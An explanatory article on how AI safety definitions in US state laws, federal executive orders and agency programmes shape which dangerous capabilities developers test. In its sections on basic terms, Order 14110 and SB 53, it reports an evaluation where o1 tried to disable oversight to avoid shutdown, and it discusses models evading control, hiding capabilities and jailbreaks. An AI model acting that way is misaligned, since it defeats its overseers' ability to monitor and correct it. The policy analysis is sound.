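# How legal and procurement definitions of AI safety shape what gets tested

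## The five parts of a legal definition of AI safety

A legal definition of AI safety is the wording in a law, executive order or government contract that sets which AI systems a rule covers and which harms count. There is no single definition. California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", while the European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risk" and "serious incidents". US federal agencies follow special rules for "high-impact AI", and their purchasing rules call for "Unbiased AI". The wording matters in practice because, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues point out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the people who can run expert tests at scale mostly work for the companies that build the models. Those people have limited time, and a legal duty that names biological weapons but leaves out fraud gives their employers a reason to hire biologists.

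### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In one evaluation of OpenAI's model o1, testers planted cues that someone was monitoring the model and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. California's expert working group cited that result in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in a public red-teaming exercise linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kennedy and colleagues describe how participants tried to get a meal-planning system to give harmful food advice and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

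An incident report is a notice to an authority that a defined kind of failure or harm has happened. Developers in California, for example, must notify the state after a "critical safety incident".

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge. US state laws set a measurable threshold by covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 as examples. They were the only models above the threshold in one public tracker in May 2026, but the tracker relies on outside estimates, so the true number may be higher. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an earlier attempt at a regulatory definition, reviewed several approaches and found none fully satisfying, partly because the frontier moves.

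A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it assesses and how it responds to them, often in if-then form. For example, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer adds certain safeguards before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A system card, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card of 2025, is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, including testing and research, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. It includes, for example, engineers writing code with an unreleased model.

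### Scope, harm, threshold, moment and proof

Legal scholars were working on definitions before any frontier AI law existed. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) divided a rule's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and when. He also argued that a legal definition should cover all the cases that need regulation and no others, be precise and understandable, be usable by officials with the information normally available to them, and survive technical change. Existing definitions of "AI" did poorly on the most important of these requirements. A definition based on the Turing test excludes self-driving cars because they do not converse, while "a system that achieves goals" includes game-playing programs that endanger nobody. Schuett advised lawmakers to avoid the term "AI" and identify the risk by the technique, application or capability that causes it.

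Recent laws mostly define AI safety by naming risks, and such a definition has five parts. The scope is which models, firms or uses the rule covers. The harm is the kind of damage that counts, and the threshold is how large that damage must be. The moment is when the duty applies, for instance before release or after an accident. The proof is what the firm must show.

This invented rule contains all five parts: before publicly releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must test whether the model can help someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon, and must publish the results. A hypothetical company has one such model due out in a month and a testing team of six. Next week, the team will ask the model questions about laboratory work, and specialists will judge whether the answers would get a novice past the difficult steps.

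If the scope threshold dropped to 10^25 operations and the other parts of the definition stayed the same, the same tests would also apply to the company's mid-sized models, including one due for release on Thursday. The effect across the industry could be large. In May 2026, the tracker that CSIS used listed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, compared with the three above 10^26.

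If the harm changes from biological weapons to cyberattacks, with the same death toll, the team needs security engineers instead of biologists, and a mock hospital network for the model to attack. If the harm is still biological weapons but the threshold drops from 50 deaths to one, the team still needs biologists, but a crude poison could now matter as much as a pathogen that spreads. The biologists would have to cover many more substances, and questions that are much more ordinary.

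If the definition required testing before internal use instead of before public release, the company would have to move next month's testing up to Monday, because its own engineers already use the model and would have to stop until the tests were complete. When testing should happen is still disputed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites an argument by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that testing shortly before public release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use.

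A few words about what counts as proof may change testing more than any other part of the definition. If an outside laboratory has to run the tests, the team spends the week on contracts and on giving outsiders safe access to the model. If a published statement of the company's "approach to biological risk" is enough, the team writes a document and may run no tests. Legislators have fought over this part. According to CSIS, a duty to use outside evaluators was added to the draft of SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final text, while Illinois kept one in its own bill.

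*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates thresholds of risk, model capability and training compute. The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, so it belongs to a rule's scope. Lawmakers like this kind of threshold because a developer can count operations, and it passes Schuett's test of practicability better than most alternatives. California's working group thought compute might be the most attractive option and cautioned against cutoffs such as employee headcount, which could miss important developers, as Inside Global Tech reported in *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). But compute is only a stand-in for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones.

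### Four ways a rule can act

Two rules with identical definitions can still lead to different testing if they require different things. The most direct kind of rule requires a specific test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples from US product law. Bicycle makers must check that brakes work for a 150-pound rider, but need not check them for a heavier rider or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of set intensity for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Prescribing a test guarantees that some testing happens, but it also determines what gets tested, and the regulator may not know enough to choose well.

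A rule can instead require a firm to disclose whatever tests it has run. Much of SB 53 works this way. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety. A third kind of rule requires a report after something has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says lawmakers must specify which events count, what information the report contains, who files it and who receives it. Such reports can alert regulators to harms that nobody listed in advance. But criteria that are too narrow miss new dangers, while overly broad ones produce so many trivial reports that regulators may overlook the important ones. The working group recommended starting narrow and revising. It also warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A reporting duty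 affects testing only indirectly, since a firm has to monitor its models to notice a reportable event.

Government can also, as a customer, require paperwork as a condition of sale, as the federal purchasing rules on Unbiased AI do. A firm may refuse, but it then loses the contract.

The newest federal instrument, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), does none of these things to developers. In it, the president told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access. The White House added that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the scheme.

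### How a disclosure duty can reward not looking

Disclosure seems the mildest of these duties, but a firm cannot disclose what it never found out. Polinsky and Shavell studied this problem in an economic model where firms do not know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out, and consumers draw sensible conclusions when a firm discloses nothing.

An example with invented figures shows how mandatory disclosure can discourage testing. Suppose a firm earns $10 million if buyers know that its product is safe, $4 million if they know that it is dangerous, and $6 million if they know that nobody has tested it. Good and bad results are equally likely. If the law makes firms publish whatever they find, a firm that tests earns $7 million on average, so a test is worth at most $1 million to it. If firms may keep quiet, buyers cannot tell a firm that found a problem from one that never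 tested, so a silent firm earns an amount between $4 million and $6 million, say $5.5 million. A firm that tests then earns either $10 million or $5.5 million, an average of $7.75 million, so the test is worth $2.25 million. If the test costs $2 million, the firm will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell write π(h) for a firm's profit when buyers know the expected harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, the value of a test is E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), the average profit when the result is public minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. This value is positive, so some firms still test, but it is smaller than it would be if they could hide bad results.

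Disclosure duties can still be worthwhile. Buyers are better off seeing the information that firms already hold, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be the better regime. Polinsky and Shavell also note that the harmful side effect of mandatory disclosure would disappear if government could perfectly regulate testing. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes however careful it was, the two regimes lead to the same outcome.

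California has gone only part of the way towards either remedy. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, a phrase that sets no minimum test. They must also comply with the safety framework they publish, so they cannot quietly drop a test they have promised, but they choose which tests to promise. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the state penalises failures to report critical safety incidents but creates no new liability for harms caused by AI.

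The model fits AI imperfectly. Consumers in the model worry about harm to themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, so AI customers probably punish companies for staying silent less than consumers in the model do. But developers can't easily remain ignorant of some dangerous abilities. For example, a company will measure its AI's skill at finding software flaws anyway, because that skill is a selling point.

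Voluntary disclosure has its own problems. Tobacco companies hid their own research for decades, as California's working group recalled. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to share stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, adds a competitive motive: a warning about a dangerous capability also shows rivals how far the laboratory has progressed, and in his model the more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often. Both problems are reasons to pair disclosure with a required minimum of testing, provided that somebody can say what the minimum should be.

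### Safety, security and fairness

Officials use "safety" and "security" loosely. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as a cyberattack or the theft of its code. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is therefore unsafe, while one that sits on a badly protected server is insecure. But governments often use "security" to mean protecting the country from people who use AI as a weapon. A tester asked for a "security evaluation" would need to know whether that means trying to break into the developer's servers or asking the model chemistry questions.

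Fairness, meaning roughly that a system does not treat groups of people unjustifiably differently, is sometimes considered part of safety and sometimes a competing goal. Kennedy and colleagues report that participants in the "AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge", which Singapore's media regulator held in late 2024, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries.

A few months later the British government instead narrowed its institute's remit. It had founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and stated that it would "not focus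 on bias or freedom of speech". The United States followed on 3 June 2025, renaming its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

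The new names' effect on testing is less clear. Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change, and its chair said that security had been the focus from the start. A government statement ten days later, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025), still included risks from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But each government did change the list of subjects it was willing to endorse publicly, and Britain's no longer included bias.

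Statutory wording has changed less than the names of the institutes. SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and New York and Illinois have adopted much of the law's approach. However, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on bipartisan draft legislation in Congress that would temporarily override some state laws.

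| Instrument | Date | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Binding, with duties that start in stages |
| US agency rules on high-impact AI | April 2025 | Binding on federal agencies |
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act |
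| US purchasing rules on Unbiased AI | July and December 2025 | Binding on agencies, and on suppliers through contracts |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Approved, with a duty to use outside evaluators |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |

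## Dangerous capabilities in US executive orders

Two US presidents have tried to define a dangerous AI model by what it can do. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 listed three kinds of dangerous ability and made developers report their test results. Donald Trump's order of June 2026 names only one, hacking, and lets developers decide whether to take part.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. The definition therefore covered both testing whether a model rates job applicants differently by race and testing whether it will describe a nerve agent.

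The reporting duties were narrower, because they applied only to "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, work in a wide range of contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gave three examples:

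- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to gain such an ability, and safeguards meant to keep users from the ability did not exempt it. Anyone applying the definition would therefore have to test what the model could do without its safeguards, since a refusal would not show that it lacked the ability.

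Nobody knows whether a model meets a definition based on abilities until someone tests the model. So Biden's order applied its duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions. State legislators later reused that figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

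The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft, and they had to report red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write red-teaming guidance. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

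This interim list did not match the definition. It omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception, although self-replication is a related worry. The word "any" set no minimum amount of testing, as in SB 53, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. Polinsky and Shavell's argument that compulsory disclosure discourages testing probably applied less strongly here, since the reports went to officials and a bad result would not have put off customers directly.

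The reporting section did not provide for publication, so outsiders cannot easily tell what companies sent. Companies may have had few test results to send, because the three models that the CSIS tracker placed above the threshold all came out in February 2025 or later, after the order was revoked. But companies also had to report training they were still planning, so the department could have received plans and descriptions of security measures before results for any finished model.

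More is known about testing done under agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute then ran the first joint evaluation by the US and British governments, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for publishing the test results, and they did not cover other frontier companies.

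Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, as the law firm McDermott recounts in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. It gave no new definition of a dangerous model to replace Biden's. The next order to define faults in AI, in July 2025, concerned "woke AI" in government purchasing. The AI Safety Institute, which soon became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), survived, so for more than a year federal testing of dangerous capabilities depended on voluntary agreements.

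### A classified score for hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on a new order. Trump planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, relays reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. It asked developers for 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

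Executive Order 14409 centers on the term "covered frontier model" but does not say which models qualify. That depends on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which officials can score each model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The White House ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build it. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this decision went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

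A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences first.

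The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give its model to power companies on 1 March could give officials access from 30 January and release the model to everyone in April. The order does not specify tests for those 30 days, set a pass mark, or require the developer to run any tests of its own.

### What the agencies produced

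The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold was classified too, and officials would share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at meetings with companies on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. If this account is right, the framework adds a condition that the order did not contain, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download, regardless of their hacking capabilities.

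According to the same sources, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the review period, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That makes the tests more realistic, because late changes can alter how a model behaves, but a developer's staff may have been using the model for months before any official sees it. METR's objection to testing shortly before release fully applies here.

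Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meetings accepted the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that nobody outside could answer, starting with which models it covers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September Trump ordered agencies to use that term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

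Whether the scheme is voluntary is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, courts would quickly block a formal permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute.

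The export controls did not depend on the new benchmark, which did not yet exist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and noted that it apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. This episode may affect what developers test more than the order's text does, because a classified threshold is hard to prepare for, while any company has a clear reason to find its own jailbreaks before someone else reports them.

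### What CAISI tests by agreement

CAISI's agreements are separate from the new framework. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review as well.

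Since the autumn, the center has been called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to the NIST page of that name, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and still concentrates on the cyber, biological and chemical risks that Lutnick named in 2025. It also examines foreign models for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Work on chemical risk continued after the June order. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center.

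Published results are patchier. The recent evaluations that NIST lists by model name include two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and has no partner's secrets to protect. Results for American models tested under the agreements are harder to find, which is unsurprising, since the agreements made no provision for publishing them.

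The June order seems to have made this worse. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. In November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026).

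CAISI did not stop publishing entirely. Later in November it issued draft guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, and another draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. But guidance on how to test does not replace test results. The arrangement could also easily be changed or ended, because no statute sets out CAISI's duties, including its management of the agreements, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July.

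### The two orders compared

| Part | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, until Commerce set other conditions | Models that pass a classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed-source models only |
| Harm | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, with three examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
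| Threshold | "Serious risk", with no figure | Classified; set by the NSA director |
| Moment | Continuous, from the planning of training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Proof | Red-team results and security measures, reported to the government | Access to the model, if the developer agrees |

The last row shows both a gain and a loss. Biden's order relied on companies to test their own models and report honestly. Under Trump's order, officials can examine the model themselves, which gives better evidence if they have the time and staff to do it properly. But a company can decline, and then the government gets neither the model nor a report.

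CAISI still names biological and chemical weapons as priorities even though they dropped out of the definition, so the government still tests for them when a developer agrees. Nuclear and radiological weapons also dropped out, and the center does not name them as priorities. Biden's instruction to the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear threats lapsed with his order, though the department may have continued the work.

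Evasion of human control is the least covered of these capabilities. It is missing from the definition of a covered frontier model and from CAISI's named priorities, but it remains in a rule for government users. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. The memorandum also called for a partnership between those agencies and frontier companies by October, including joint red-teaming, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The June order does not cover discriminatory outputs, which Biden's definition of red-teaming had included.

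### Is a cyber threshold enough?

The best argument for a threshold based only on hacking is that officials can measure hacking ability. Another article in Just Security praises the order for this reason, as the basis for a workable mandatory scheme, but regrets that the administration did not make it binding. A tester can give a model a copy of flawed software and see whether it breaks in. The result is usually clear, and the tester can repeat the trial thousands of times without hurting anyone. Nobody can safely run a full test of a biological weapon, so testers have to estimate how much a model would help a novice, and the methods for doing this are still unsettled. NIST is accepting comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) until 22 February 2027.

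Hacking was also the urgent problem in spring 2026, after Mythos, and a few weeks' warning helps people defend against it. A water company that gets a capable model early can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems. A hospital could do much less with a month's notice that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Secrecy can be defended on similar grounds. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a detailed public benchmark could show attackers how to improve their own systems, but that a fully confidential process stops customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether officials apply the rules consistently. Officials could meet much of that objection with little added risk by publishing which kinds of ability count while keeping the tasks and scores secret.

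Critics say the definition is too narrow. The AI Now Institute, a research group, says the leaked details do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A model that can deceive its overseers might also hide its skill at hacking, so a low score on hacking tests would mean little unless testers had also looked for deception.

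Cyber ability is a reasonable proxy for other dangerous capabilities in large general-purpose models. Those that hack best are likely to be among the most capable at chemistry and biology too, and nothing in Trump's June order stops officials from testing those subjects once they have access. But a specialised model trained on genetic sequences might be useful to someone designing a virus and yet be unable to write working code. Biden's order would have covered such a model if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Under Trump's order, the model would score close to zero on cyber ability, and its developer would have no reason to contact the NSA.

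## Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law

California's SB 53 defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", by how many people an AI model could help to kill or injure, or how much property it could help to destroy, rather than by the model's abilities. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word. It is broader than the one in Trump's June order, since it covers weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. But the state laws would not cover the specialised genetic model either, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

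The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, the same as Biden used, and later training by the developer counts towards it. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and another 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning therefore qualifies. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, passed $500 million in the previous year.

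### The definition clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

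- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Tests of dangers that specialists already discuss, such as help with known pathogens, give the most relevant evidence on whether a risk is foreseeable. Developers do not need to search for dangers that nobody has imagined, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it, because any danger they find becomes foreseeable. "Material" implies a minimum probability, but the statute gives no figure. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which would probably have made developers study less likely accidents as well.

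"Materially contribute" means that the model need not cause the harm alone. Testers have to show that it makes a real difference at some step that matters, which is easier than showing that it could carry out a whole attack by itself. The clause covers a developer's storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, so how testers should treat safeguards depends on the risk they are assessing. They can reasonably leave safeguards on when assessing the risk from customers, but should turn them off when assessing the risk from theft, since a thief could remove them. To assess the risk from theft, they should also try to break into the servers where the company keeps the model.

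The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion make many ordinary safety tests irrelevant to catastrophic risk. For example, a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user produces no evidence about catastrophic risk, however serious the result. A test of whether a model could destroy valuable data is relevant, because "property" includes intangible property. But SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a developer need not test whether its model could reduce a company's market value by $2 billion with a false rumour.

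The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. Suppose a model runs 20,000 separate frauds that cost victims $60,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. In July 2025 the bill still covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the frauds would easily have qualified as one scheme. Under the enacted wording, a developer can argue that they are 20,000 incidents, each far too small to count. The developer therefore has much more reason to test whether one attack could spread to thousands of victims, for instance through a software update, than to test small frauds repeated at scale.

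Testing under the weapons clause requires specialists who can judge whether the model's help is at expert level. The clause does not require tests on guns or conventional explosives, even though a large bomb can kill more than 50 people.

The second kind of conduct changed most during 2025. The July version of the California bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The final text counts a cyberattack only when no human meaningfully supervises it. The relevant test is now to leave the model alone in a mock network and see how far it gets. Testing how much faster a human hacker works with the model's help is no longer necessary. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on hospitals and 60 patients died, the attack would not fit this clause,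 although attacks directed by humans are probably easier to carry out than autonomous ones.

Evidence on evading control comes from tests like the one in which o1 sometimes tried to disable its monitoring. Testers can also check whether a model escapes from a closed test environment or hides its abilities. The clause does not cover error. If a model running a chemical plant as instructed misread a sensor and opened the wrong valve, killing 60 workers, it would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but that is not on the list of crimes. The definition therefore gives no reason to test the model's reliability in the plant.

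SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess what a federal agency might lawfully do with its model. In practice this removes little testing, because the same abilities matter when anyone else uses the model. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Evaluators can check this by running the attack again with the model removed or replaced by a much weaker one. If the attack works just as well, the developer need not examine every product that contains its model. The third exclusion, for public information, has the largest effect on how evaluators work.

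### When the dangerous information is already public

If a model correctly outlines the chemistry for making a certain nerve agent, a university textbook may contain the same outline. SB 53 excludes risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A tester therefore has to find out what the model adds, most directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

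In a hypothetical study, 80 volunteers with no laboratory training each write a plan for making the agent. Half can use the internet and a library, and the other half can also use the model. Chemists then judge whether each plan would get past the difficult steps. If 4 of the 40 volunteers without the model and 6 of the 40 with it succeed, the difference could easily be chance, and the developer has some support for saying that the model adds little. If 16 of the 40 with the model succeed, the success rate rises from 10% to 40%, which is hard to explain by public information alone.

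The volunteers in the comparison group must not use any chatbot, because the exclusion compares the model with sources other than foundation models. A developer cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. This rule is sensible, since otherwise every company could use the others' models as an excuse. It also makes the study harder to run, because researchers have to block the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

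"Substantially similar form" is open to interpretation. If a model combines facts scattered across fifty papers into one protocol, a developer could argue that the information was already public, while a critic could reply that nobody had published the protocol itself. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and explains what went wrong gives help that no textbook contains. Evaluators who want evidence relevant to the definition should therefore spend less time on quiz questions and more on long practical tasks where the user gets stuck.

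One version of the vetoed SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, made the comparison explicit. It counted an ability as a "hazardous capability" only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. Developers would have had to compare the difficulty of the whole attack with and without the model. SB 53's comparison covers only the information the model provides, and the law does not require a study. A developer may ask a chemist to spend a day searching for each of the model's answers, which is far cheaper but shows little about whether a novice could have found and used them.

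### What the firm must write and publish

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own tests and the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including those thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer that never uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

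The July version was more demanding. It required "specific detail", including the firm's testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. None of the ten topics in the final law mentions testing procedures.

The second document is a transparency report, which the firm must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card. Deployment does not include internal use or letting another company use the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a firm may use a model internally for months before it has to publish a report.

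Large developers have a separate, weaker duty for models they use internally. They must send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The summaries are confidential, whereas the July version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments themselves.

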